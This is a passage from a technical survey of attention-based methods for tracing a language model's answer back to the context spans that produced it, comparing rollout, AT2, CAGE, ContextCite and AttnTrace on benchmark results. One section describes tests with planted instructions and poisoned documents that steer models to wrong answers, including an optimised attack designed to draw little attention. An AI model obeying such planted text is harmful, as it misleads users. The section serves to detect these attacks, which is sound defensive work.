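| Flow | 0.45 | 0.45 |

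Both methods give sentence A much more credit, but neither ranks it first. They assume that half of every vector comes from the residual connection and that the next head copies all parts of the vector equally. A real head may extract only the figure from the vector at "sum", in which case sentence A supplied everything. A removal test would probably show this, because hiding sentence A in all layers removes the figure from both places, while hiding sentence B still lets the model attend to "40" directly.

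Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced one token at a time with an "unknown" marker, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and computed rank correlations between these changes and the attention scores.

| Layer | Attention weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
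| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The weights in layer 3 are not a useful guide to which tokens matter, while rollout and flow improve with depth. But the plain weights in the first layer, before any mixing, did almost as well as either method at its best. Abnar and Zuidema did not test the average over all layers, so the table doesn't show how much mean pooling would lose. On a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, all three methods correlated with gradients at only 0.09 to 0.14 in the last layer.

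Neither method suits long documents well. Flow takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of tokens, and *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left it out of its experiments for that reason. Rollout is much faster, but it requires attention weights from every input position as well as from the output tokens. For 8,000 tokens and 32 layers, the attention tables, averaged over heads, contain 2 billion numbers, or about 4 gigabytes at two bytes each.

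Sinks cause a more basic problem. Abnar and Zuidema experimented on models that attend in both directions, and they warn that in models that cannot attend to later tokens, rollout and flow will favour the first tokens. Suppose every position gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token in each layer. Rollout then moves 30% of the remaining credit to that token per layer, and none returns, because the first token can attend only to itself. After 32 layers, 0.7^32, or about 0.001%, is left for the rest of the input. Rollout counts all the credit moved to the first token as transferred content, although sink vectors contain very little.

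Rollout can also erase the differences between output tokens. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*) analyse this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is 0 if all rows of a table are the same and 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap. When tables are multiplied, the coefficient of the result is at most the product of their coefficients. If every layer had a coefficient of 0.9, the coefficient after 32 layers would be at most about 0.03, and every position would have nearly the same ranking of sources. In their models, which predict age from blood measurements, rollout did become more uniform with depth. They present rollout as a description of how attention spreads and explicitly not as a causal explanation.

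### How much mixing is there?

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses gradients to estimate how much of the vector at each position in BERT still depends on that position's input token. The input token's median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth.

Even so, a simple linear transformation, followed by a search for the most similar input token in the same text, recovered 93% of the original tokens from the last layer. In 70% of cases, the original token was still the largest single contributor to its vector. A heatmap that labels a position with its original word therefore usually shows the largest contributor, but it leaves out most of the rest.

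How much this mixing affects span scores depends on where the mixed-in information came from. If the vector for "million" contains information from "40" in the same sentence, attention to either token counts towards the same span. Brunner and colleagues found that most of the context in a vector came from nearby tokens, although distant ones contributed more in deeper layers. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, similarly found that the first layer of GPT-2 attends more to nearby tokens regardless of their content, which helps it join pieces of a word such as "Liber" and "tarian". Sentence-level scores should therefore suffer less from mixing than token-level heatmaps. The remaining risk is greatest for words that refer to another sentence, such as "that sum". Brunner and colleagues' percentages may also be quite different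 for a language model with a long document, because BERT reads in both directions and their texts had at most 92 tokens.

### Attention that cancels out

Brunner and colleagues also showed that part of the attention in a head can have no effect on its output. The output is a weighted sum of value vectors, one per position, each with d entries. If there are more positions than entries, some value vectors must be linear combinations of others, so the weights can change without changing the sum. With n positions, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change them while they still sum to 1. For 8,000 tokens and vectors with 128 entries, that is at least 7,871.

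They therefore split the weights into a part that affects the output and a part that cancels out, and call the first *effective attention*. In BERT, attention to separators peaks in the middle layers, but this peak disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with the evidence from vector lengths. Effective attention matched the original weights exactly for texts of up to 64 tokens, the number of dimensions in BERT's value vectors, and diverged from them as texts grew longer.

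The result has two weaknesses. First, the proof considers any set of weights that sums to 1, while a real head has to compute its weights from a query and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises this objection and finds that the dimension of the keys limits which alternative weights are possible. For example, a 128-dimensional query cannot produce every possible pattern of weights over 8,000 positions. Second, effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so its values can't be read as each span's share. Naim and Asher's alternative, "efficient" attention, keeps the weights a probability distribution.

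Effective attention removes weight that makes no difference to the head's output, but it cannot tell whether later layers use that output.

### Influence through generated text

A span can also influence an answer through something the model wrote earlier. Suppose a prompt contains two facts:

- P1: "Tickets for the class cost 25 times 12 euros."
- P2: "The school pays back 50 euros."

The model first writes G1, "The tickets cost 300 euros", and then G2, "So the trip costs 250 euros." While it writes G2, it can read "300" in its own text and has little reason to return to P1. Suppose the attention, rescaled to ignore everything else, is as follows:

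| | P1 | P2 | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| G2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Among the prompt spans, P2 has five times the score of P1 for the final sentence. These scores would not lead a reader checking the 250 euros to the ticket price.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) solves this by treating generated text as an intermediate source. Its method, CAGE, links each generated token or sentence to everything before it, with weights scaled to sum to 1. It then passes the credit for generated text back to that text's sources. G1's share of 0.70 goes mostly to P1, which now gets 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.68, while P2 gets 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.32.

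For longer answers, the method adds up all chains of links at once. If A is the table of direct links, the total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)^(−1)

The terms cover chains of one link, two links, three links and so on. The sum is finite because text can only influence what comes after it.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using arithmetic problems, multi-step questions, and lists of facts copied from the prompt. They deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE outperformed direct links alone in every comparison they report, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two tasks.

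Most of this improvement came from links that the researchers measured by altering the input. The gains were smaller when they computed the links by multiplying attention by a gradient-based score. On the arithmetic problems with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the area under the probability curve, where lower is better, fell only from 0.223 to 0.218 with these links, compared with 0.195 to 0.154 with links based on deleting sentences. The researchers did not test attention weights on their own.

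The graph also inherits errors from its links. If attention scores make G1 seem more influential than it is, the method will pass too much credit to P1. Walker and Ewetz say their graph is an abstraction and does not describe the model's internal computation. They also assume that influence passes along a chain in fixed proportions. This assumption fails if, for example, the model copies only one word of G1 and that word came from P2.

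A removal test can miss the same indirect route. It usually keeps the generated text fixed, so when the tester hides P1, the model can still read "300 euros" in G1. The probability of G2 may then hardly change. Scoring the whole response avoids this because the drop in probability appears at G1. The tester can also hide P1 and have the model regenerate the whole answer.

### Feed-forward layers and negative contributions

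Feed-forward layers can add content that did not come from the input. When a model writes "the German capital", a head may copy information about "Berlin" from the document, and a feed-forward layer may then add what the model learned about Berlin in training. The attention weights would point to the sentence that mentions Berlin, even if that sentence doesn't say Berlin is a capital. Pooled attention, vector lengths, rollout and flow all leave out the feed-forward step.

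Attention weights also cannot be negative, although a span can make the output less likely. Suppose the article contains an old estimate of 30 million euros and the final cost of 40 million, and the model is about to write "40". One head's attention weight is 0.3 on the estimate and 0.2 on the final cost. If the vector copied from the estimate changes the score of "40" by −2 per unit of weight, and the vector from the final cost changes it by +5, the contributions are −0.6 and +1.0. The estimate is the attended source because it has the larger weight, even though it lowered the score of "40".

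Most proposed repairs do not solve this problem. The length of a vector is never negative, and CAGE sets negative links to zero. Walker and Ewetz got worse results when they kept the negative links, and they explain that negative values can cancel out or change sign repeatedly along a chain. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines attention with gradients, which reveal the sign, and then discards the negative contributions. This prevents the old estimate from being named as the source, but it requires a backward pass and does not show that the estimate worked against the output. A removal test does show this, because hiding the estimate makes "40" more likely, so the measured drop is negative.

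## Should every head and layer count equally?

Averaging over heads and layers needs no data beyond the attention weights of the answer being traced. It also reduces noise, because chance differences in how heads weight a span tend to cancel out. The objection is that only a few heads retrieve content from the input, so the rest can outweigh them in the average.

### When the average picks the wrong span

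Suppose one head in a model with 1,024 heads places 0.6 of its attention on the span that supplied the answer and none on an unrelated span, the distractor. Each of the other heads places slightly more attention on the distractor than on the span that supplied the answer.

| | True source | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| One retrieving head | 0.600 | 0 |
| Each of the other 1,023 heads | 0.010 | 0.012 |
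| Sum over all heads | 10.83 | 12.28 |
| Average | 0.0106 | **0.0120** |

The distractor gets a higher average attention score than the correct span. Each of the 1,023 non-retrieving heads gives the distractor only 0.002 more attention, but together these differences outweigh the one retrieving head. With four retrieving heads instead of one, the correct span would have the higher average.

The average would do much better if the other heads' biases were random. If their differences between the two spans were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the true source would score higher about 97% of the time, even with a single retrieving head. Averaging reduces independent noise but keeps any bias that many heads share, such as a bias toward long spans or nearby text.

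Heads in real models differ in this way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted three heads of Phi-3.5-mini for the football answer described earlier. Head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to the three field-goal distances in the match report. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 attended to other, seemingly unrelated words.

### Learning a weight for each head

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, uses removals to learn how much each head should count. It first computes one number per head for each span s, by summing the head's attention over the span's tokens and averaging over the output tokens:

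f(s, l, h) = 1/|Y| × the sum of A(t, l, h, i) over all tokens i in s and all tokens t in the output Y

The span score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with one learned coefficient θ per head:

score(s) = the sum of θ(l, h) × f(s, l, h) over all layers l and heads h

If all the coefficients are equal and positive, AT2 ranks spans exactly as plain averaging does, and training starts from that point. It then proceeds as follows:

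1. Take an example with a context and an output that the model wrote from it.
2. Hide each context token with probability 1/2 and record the probability p of the same output. Do this 32 times with different random choices.
3. For each of the 32 removals, add up the scores of the tokens that remained visible. This sum is AT2's prediction of how likely the output still is.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the predictions follow the recorded probabilities more closely, on average over all examples.

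The loss for one example is

loss = −correlation(predicted sums, log(p / (1 − p)))

where the correlation is Pearson's, taken over the 32 removals. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), spread out probabilities that would otherwise bunch together near 0 or 1, which suits a linear prediction better. Because a correlation ignores scale, doubling every coefficient changes nothing. AT2's scores therefore rank the spans but are not shares of attention.

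Suppose a model has two heads and the context has two spans, A and B. Head 1 gives 0.6 of its attention to A and none to B, while head 2 gives 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. With equal weights, A's mean score is 0.35 and B's is 0.40, so B is the attended source.

| Visible spans | Probability of the output | Log-odds | Prediction with equal weights | Prediction with head 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
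| A | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.08 | −2.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with log-odds | | | 0.71 | 0.997 |

The output depends almost entirely on A. Training would shift nearly all the weight to head 1, and A would become the top-ranked span.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes of the model. This training is done once per model. Afterwards, AT2 needs only the attention weights from the original, complete input. *ContextCite* instead fits a separate linear model to each answer, which takes at least 32 passes per answer for similar quality. At that rate, it uses as much compute as AT2's training after about 2,000 answers.

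### How AT2 compares with plain averaging

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three sets of questions about documents, with 400 examples each. They measured the drop in log-probability after hiding the five top-ranked sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing sources at random. AT2 consistently did better than plain averaging and gradients. The advantage mattered most for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did poorly but AT2 still came close to methods that remove sources many times for every answer.

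Two examples from the paper's appendix show how the models differ. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised an article about an online gambling firm, its averaged attention highlighted nearly the same passages as AT2. Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about whether *Life* and *Strictly Slots* were both monthly magazines in 1998. Its averaged attention highlighted sentences about *Manga Life*, *Newport Life Magazine* and a Japanese comics magazine called *Sylph*, but none about the two magazines in the question. AT2 highlighted a sentence on how often *Life* appeared and another on the contents of *Strictly Slots*, along with several about unrelated magazines.

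On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, most of the passages in each prompt were irrelevant. Keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and asking again also improved the answers, more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by a linear model fitted to 32 removals for each answer.

The coefficients did not reveal a simple rule that could replace the training. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers for Phi-3.5-mini, but were spread more evenly over all layers for Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. Using only the middle layers would therefore discard many useful heads in the last two models.

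Learned coefficients cannot fix every weakness of attention. AT2 adds up one score per span, so it cannot represent two passages that matter only together, or two that can replace each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention contributes to the whole distribution over next tokens. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, although it writes only one.

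### Trained weights for documents, audio and video

Yan and colleagues applied the same idea in OmniTrace. Their default method averages all heads in the last third of the layers. The trained version starts from those weights and adjusts a weight for every head in the model, using 32 random removals per question. Its target is the log-probability instead of the log-odds. They divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with weights trained on the other four, so that no question was scored with weights trained on it.

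The table compares the lift of both versions with that of hiding one span at a time.

| Model | Ranking | Video | Audio | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Last third, equal weights | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 |
| | Trained weights | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.374 |
| | Hiding one span at a time | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Last third, equal weights | 0.024 | 0.136 | 0.105 |
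| | Trained weights | 0.067 | 0.169 | 0.432 |
| | Hiding one span at a time | 0.037 | 0.189 | 0.451 |

Training made little difference for Qwen2.5-Omni, the model on which the researchers had chosen the default setting. For MiniCPM-o, it quadrupled the lift on documents, from 0.105 to 0.432, and nearly tripled it on video. MiniCPM-o's attention weights therefore contained the information, but averaging the late layers equally hid most of it. The training also took less compute than AT2's. The 400 document questions, at 32 removals each, required about 12,800 passes.

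The location of the trained weights explains part of the difference. In MiniCPM-o, the last third of the layers held only 18% to 21% of the total absolute weight, less than an even spread would give. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the late layers held about 35%, which matches an even spread because they make up 10 of that model's 28 layers.

About half of the trained weights for Qwen2.5-Omni were negative, so attention from those heads lowers a span's score. Negative weights can cancel a bias that heads share. Suppose head X gives 0.30 to a short relevant passage and 0.35 to a long irrelevant one, partly because of their lengths. Head Y responds almost only to length and gives them 0.05 and 0.30. Subtracting half of Y's attention from X's leaves 0.275 for the short passage and 0.20 for the long one, so the relevant passage now ranks first. This may be why the trained scores, as noted earlier, hardly depend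 on span size.

A head can have a negative weight without working against the output. If two heads have nearly the same attention pattern, training may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one, and only their sum matters. Qwen2.5-Omni has 784 heads, so many of their patterns probably overlap. The weights are therefore poor evidence of what any single head does, though they are still useful for ranking spans.

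Yan and colleagues also tested a simpler choice, the last layer alone. Each cell shows the lift for the last third of the layers and then for the last layer. Some values differ slightly from those in the previous table because the comparison used different random spans.

| Model | Video | Audio | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.016 → 0.014 | 0.069 → 0.048 | 0.348 → 0.306 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.143 → 0.091 | 0.105 → 0.092 |
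| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.033 → 0.008 | 0.112 → 0.045 | 0.316 → 0.125 |

Using only the last layer never gave better results, and for Qwen3-Omni it lost more than half of the lift on every kind of input. A likely reason is that earlier layers have already copied the relevant content to the output position, so the last layer can attend elsewhere without losing it.

### Finding useful heads without removals

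Yan and colleagues leave open how to choose heads or layers without removal data. Other researchers have tried signals such as copying, similarity of meaning, the shape of a head's attention, and the scores before softmax.

Retrieval heads attend to the part of a long document that the model is copying. The standard way to find them is to insert a short passage into a long, unrelated text and ask the model to repeat it. A head scores well if the token it attends to most is usually the one the model is copying. According to *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, Wu and colleagues found that only a small set of heads behaves this way, and that disabling them substantially harms recall from long texts.

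The submission argues that the copying test is too narrow for citations because answers often paraphrase their sources, so it selects heads by meaning instead. The model answers questions about 200 documents, and a separate embedding model finds the source sentence most similar to each clause of the answers. A head gains credit when its most attended token is in that sentence, and loses credit when it concentrates on one sentence even though none resembles the clause. Some heads in Qwen2.5-7B scored well on both tests, but the meaning test also identified others in the upper layers.

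The method then uses only the best head. On LongBench-Cite, a set of questions and summarisation tasks with long documents, its citations had an F1 between 82.7 and 86.4 for four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the selected head scored 82.7, while choosing citations directly by embedding similarity, the signal used to select the head, scored only 65.8. Averaging the best 3, 5 or 10 heads progressively lowered the F1, but only to 81.2. The experiments did not include an average over all heads.

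These scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences support each statement. They do not show that the model used those sentences, because no test removed them to see whether the output changed. The submission's limitations section describes a different project, so it does not explain where this method fails.

**Concentration.** In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences of a model's written reasoning influence the rest. They looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four positions later. They measured the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values are far above the others. For example, the kurtosis is about 8 if nine sentences receive 0.01 each and a tenth receives 0.11, but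 only 1 if five receive 0.01 each and five receive 0.03 each.

The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the data were 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems. Heads' kurtosis was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two halves of the problems. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the average for randomly chosen heads was already 0.45. Disabling receiver heads also reduced the model's accuracy more than disabling random heads.

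To measure a sentence's influence, Bogdan and colleagues generated the rest of the solution many times, both with that sentence and with a different one in its place. They found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between this influence and the attention from receiver heads, and they acknowledge that a sentence's position in the text distorts the attention scores. Any sharp focus also produces high kurtosis, so a head that attends to a sink inside one sentence could qualify as a receiver head. Receiver heads may help a reader find the turning points of a long solution, but they are a doubtful basis for tracing a particular statement.

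**Scores before softmax.** Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *RCSTAT*, rank heads by comparing two groups of query-key scores: those between the output and the prompt, X, and those of the output tokens with each other, Y. Output tokens usually score higher with each other because they are close together. A head is therefore interesting if the prompt often scores higher:

relative contextualization = the average of max(X − Y, 0)

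For example, if the prompt scores are 5 and 1 and the output scores are 2 and 4, subtracting each output score from each prompt score gives 3, 1, −1 and −3. Setting the negative differences to zero gives an average of 1. A head with the same output scores but prompt scores of 1 and 0 would get zero. An attention sink has little effect on this average because it is one of many prompt positions. For long outputs, the researchers replace the average with an upper bound that is faster to compute.

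The method re-ranks the heads for each answer and needs no labels or training. Mahapatra and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on the same two datasets of human-marked sources that Ding and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of phrases traced to the right passage.

| Heads used | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 90.5 | 77.9 |
| 20 highest-ranked | 93.9 | 79.4 |
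| 20 lowest-ranked | 29.5 | 2.8 |

Some heads are clearly useless for attribution, and accuracy remained far lower with the lowest-ranked heads even when the researchers used 800 of them. Yet including all of these heads lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.4 points compared with using the best 20. The useless heads therefore dilute the average only slightly for this model and these mostly copied phrases, which fits the appendix example in which averaging worked for Llama.

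**The strongest head in each layer.** Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, don't select a fixed set of heads. Their method, MACS, takes the highest attention weight that any head in a layer gives to an input token, and multiplies the results over all layers:

score of token i = the product over all layers l of (0.8 × the largest A(t, l, h, i) over all heads h + 0.2)

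The 0.2 keeps the product above zero when a token receives no attention in one layer. The product favours steady attention across layers. In a three-layer model, a token with maxima of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. A token with 0.9, 0.9 and 0 scores only 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.169, although its maxima have a larger sum. The full method first divides the attention on generated text equally among the input tokens, but this step made almost no difference in tests.

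A single head can still have a large effect. If it raises a layer's maximum from 0.05 to 0.6, the token's score almost triples, whatever the other heads in that layer do. But the rule would also give a high score to an attention sink in the document, because some head in nearly every layer is likely to give it a high weight.

Lan and colleagues tested how well MACS ranks the words of the correct answer within a short passage, using Llama-3.1-8B and 350 questions. The average area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.601. Replacing the maximum over heads with a mean lowered it to 0.570, a small difference given the margin of error of about 0.03 on the first figure. Attention rollout reached only 0.147. All of these figures are higher than a user could expect in practice, because the researchers computed the result at every generated token and kept the best one, which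 requires knowing the correct answer.

### Do the same heads work for other tasks?

Within one model, heads selected on one dataset transfer fairly well to others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 once on the task of interest and once on Dolly 15k, a general instruction dataset, and the two versions performed similarly. Dolly contains summaries and questions about a text, much like the test data, so this mainly shows transfer between datasets rather than tasks. The result for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B is stronger evidence, because coefficients trained on problems in law, logic and mathematics also worked for tracing answers to opinion questions about global issues.

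The head that *Reading Citations from Attention* selected for Qwen2.5-7B was also useful across tasks, but its F1 was higher on summaries of government reports (88.9) than on HotpotQA's multi-document questions (67.9). A head can remain useful after further training. The head chosen for Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 83.5 on that model and 86.4 on LongCite-8B, a version that other researchers had trained to write citations.

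However, different tasks may need different numbers of heads. Mahapatra and colleagues found that a few heads scored high on most inputs, but meeting summaries involved about nine times as many high-scoring heads as simple questions. A short list of heads chosen on simple questions could therefore miss heads that matter for a summary. OmniTrace's trained weights worked on new questions of the same kinds, but Yan and colleagues do not report training the weights on one task and applying them to another.

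There is little reason to expect a selection of heads to transfer between model families. *Reading Citations from Attention* reports that Wu and colleagues' retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 between the base and chat versions of a model but below 0.1 between families. A developer who switches to another family should therefore select the heads again. For a new task on the same model, the developer should at least run a removal test on a sample of answers, because learned weights can do worse than equal ones, as AT2's did on planted false documents.

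## How often does the method find the text that mattered?

The method's measured accuracy depends on what counts as the right source. Some studies compare the sources that received attention with sentences that a person or another model picked out. Others plant text in the input and check whether the method finds it, or hide the top-ranked spans and measure how much less likely the output becomes. Attribution by attention gets more than 90 out of 100 on some of these tests but does worse than a simple text-similarity search on others.

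### Sources chosen by a language model

The highest figures come from ClinTrace, which averages attention over all heads and layers. Yan and colleagues ran it on 1,603 radiology reports and 1,405 doctor-patient conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 listed the source sentences that it judged each summary sentence to be based on. The table gives the F1 between each method's list and Claude's, with the percentage of exact matches in brackets.

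| Method | Qwen3-8B, radiology | Qwen3-8B, dialogue | HuatuoGPT, radiology | HuatuoGPT, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace | 92.15 (75.6) | 88.48 (60.6) | 97.22 (92.2) | 94.09 (58.2) |
| Self-citation | 28.54 (2.7) | 34.10 (0.5) | 32.63 (0.5) | 41.93 (0.9) |
| Similarity, model's own encoder | 34.89 (5.0) | 39.75 (0.4) | 36.33 (0.9) | 38.54 (0.6) |
| Similarity, CLIP | 31.74 (3.2) | 37.43 (0.5) | 33.73 (0.6) | 33.54 (0.3) |
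| Random choice | 27.34 (2.8) | 31.04 (0.4) | 27.97 (2.3) | 30.31 (0.6) |

Random choice scores around 30 because the documents are short, sometimes only four sentences. Exact match is a stricter test, and on dialogues ClinTrace failed it for about four in ten summary sentences, by leaving out a source or adding a wrong one. On a further 257 dialogues with an image, its F1 for whether to cite the image was 81 to 82, compared with 43 to 48 for random choice.

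Claude's labels show which source sentences support a summary sentence, not which ones influenced it. Claude is asked which source sentences the summary sentence is "derived from", but it sees only the two texts and has to judge by their meaning. Yan and colleagues call their attribution "correlational, not causal". They checked 100 of the labels by hand and found agreement in line with earlier work, but give no figure. Support and influence probably differ less here than for general questions, because a model cannot have learned in training what a particular patient said. But it can still add its own medical knowledge, and a source sentence that supports those words may not have influenced them.

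The other methods' scores are harder to believe. Self-citation barely beats random choice in the ClinTrace paper, but it sometimes works well in other studies. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen-2-7B to cite the passages behind a wrong answer, 86% to 92% of its citations pointed to the false documents they had planted. The ClinTrace paper prints its prompts for summarising and judging but not the one that asked for citations, so the models may have picked the wrong sentences or failed to follow the expected format. Formatting problems did occur in the OmniTrace experiments, where Yan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni to cite time spans in audio clips. Of the 120 answers that contained a span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions.

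The similarity baselines are weak too. A radiology summary reuses many words from the report, so a good text encoder should do much better than chance, but CLIP was built to match images with captions. Yan and colleagues used a dedicated sentence encoder for another test in the same paper but did not try it on source attribution. ClinTrace's scores are good evidence that attention can lead a reader to the supporting sentence in a short document. Its lead of at least 48 points over every alternative is little evidence of how attention compares with a well-built competitor.

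### Evidence that people marked

The OmniTrace experiments include two datasets with human labels. In the first, each of 400 questions comes with 15 quotes from a long document (about ten text passages and five images), and annotators marked about 19% of the quotes as evidence. In the second, annotators marked the relevant stretch of a video. The method sums attention over each span, as ClinTrace does, but averages over only the last third of the layers. The results are for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. AUROC is the probability that a marked span ranks above an unmarked one.

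| Ranking | Documents: AUROC | Documents: top quote is marked | Video: AUROC | Video: top second is marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 19% | 0.500 | 22% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.763 | 53% | 0.604 | 29% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.721 | 66% | 0.549 | 31% |
| ContextCite | 0.743 | 64% | 0.566 | 34% |
| Summed attention | 0.829 | 70% | 0.637 | 23% |

On documents, summed attention matched the annotators' choices better than any other method, and annotators had marked its top quote as evidence 70% of the time. Length bias explains little of this result. Summed attention favours long spans and marked quotes tend to be long, but the version with trained head weights has almost no length bias and still reached 0.815.

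On video, attention was the best method for finding the right region, but its highest-scoring second was marked hardly more often than a random one. Either removal method would work better for jumping to a single moment in a video.

Annotators mark the evidence a correct answer needs, which may differ from what the model used. An AI judge rated only 24% of Qwen2.5-Omni's document answers as fully correct. If a wrong answer came from an irrelevant quote, attributing the answer to that quote is correct but counts as an error. Yan and colleagues report that when the answer was correct, annotators had marked the top quote as evidence in 90% of cases. Some of the increase for correct answers may also be because those questions were easier.

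The agreement depends on the model. When the method selected a set of quotes instead of ranking them all, its F1 against the annotators' choice was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.61 for the larger Qwen3-Omni-30B, but only 0.26 for MiniCPM-o 4.5.

### Planted text

When testers plant the text that causes an answer, they know which text a method should find. In the AttnTrace experiments, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction at five random places in a long document, telling the model to give a certain wrong answer, and split the document into 100-word pieces. In a separate test, they added five false documents per question to a search collection and gave the model the 50 passages that the search returned. Each attribution method then named five pieces of text as the source of the wrong answer.

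The table shows the percentage of named pieces that contained planted text, as a range over three datasets. Picking at random would give about 3% to 6% for instructions and 10% for false documents. The last column shows the time per answer with Llama-3.1-8B over all six datasets.

| Method | Instructions, Llama-3.1-8B | False documents, Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions, Qwen-2-7B | False documents, Qwen-2-7B | Seconds |
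|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct average attention | 72–81 | 75–87 | 57–68 | 79–83 | 0.7–3.3 |
| AT2 | 86–95 | 60–66 | 64–84 | 75–79 | 1.1–4.0 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99 | 89–96 | 93–94 | 95–99 | 6–44 |
| Self-citation | 21–25 | 61–74 | 11–16 | 86–92 | 0.7–3.4 |
| Gradient | 5–8 | 11–33 | 8–12 | 0–3 | 1.1–11 |
| Keeping one piece at a time | 94–98 | 74–87 | 93–94 | 75–86 | 1.8–5.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 17–21 | 24–34 | 25–36 | 43–49 | 19–464 |
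| ContextCite | 72–90 | 74–83 | 62–74 | 81–83 | 102–648 |

Plain averaging found most of the planted text in about a second or two and was roughly as accurate as ContextCite. AttnTrace's top-token averaging and random subsets improved on plain averaging in every test but took about ten times as long. Keeping one piece at a time means giving the model a single piece of text and recording how likely the wrong answer becomes. On planted instructions, this was as accurate as AttnTrace and took about a fifth of the time or less, because each run processes only 100 words instead of the whole document.

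Self-citation did far better on false documents than on instructions, because the model is asked for passages that support its answer, and a false document appears to support it while an instruction doesn't.

Finding planted text may be easier than finding ordinary evidence. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues used an optimisation program to write planted texts meant to produce the wrong answer while attracting little attention in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and placed each after ten genuine documents. The attack worked on 94% to 98% of 50 questions, but AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first every time. The optimised texts still received at least about three times the average attention of genuine documents. This is reassuring for someone investigating an attack, but a single sentence that supplies a date to a summary may not stand out as much.

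### Why leave-one-out misses repeated text

Leave-one-out did poorly on planted text, even though it scores each span by its drop in the removal test, because the text was planted in five copies. If any one copy is enough to produce the wrong answer, hiding one changes almost nothing, since the other four remain. Small chance effects of hiding unrelated passages can then exceed the scores of all five copies.

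*ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by hiding many spans at once. Like AT2's training, it hides each span with probability 1/2, records the log-odds of the original output, and typically repeats this 32 times. It then fits a linear model for that output alone, predicting the log-odds based on which spans were present, and uses the model's weights as the spans' scores.

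The fitting procedure, Lasso, pushes a span's weight towards zero unless the span clearly matters. Usually only a few sentences matter, so 32 runs were enough in one example where Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica with a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, as a linear model assumes.

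That assumption fails when text is repeated. In this example, the output has a probability of 0.9 when the necessary text is present and 0.01 when it is not. The table shows the score of each relevant passage in three situations. ContextCite's scores are in log-odds and leave out Lasso's shrinkage, so they can be compared with each other but not with the scores in other columns.

| Situation | Leave-one-out | Keeping one passage at a time | ContextCite |
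|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages, either is enough | 0 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Five passages, any one is enough | 0 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Two passages, both needed | 4.5 | 0 | 3.4 |

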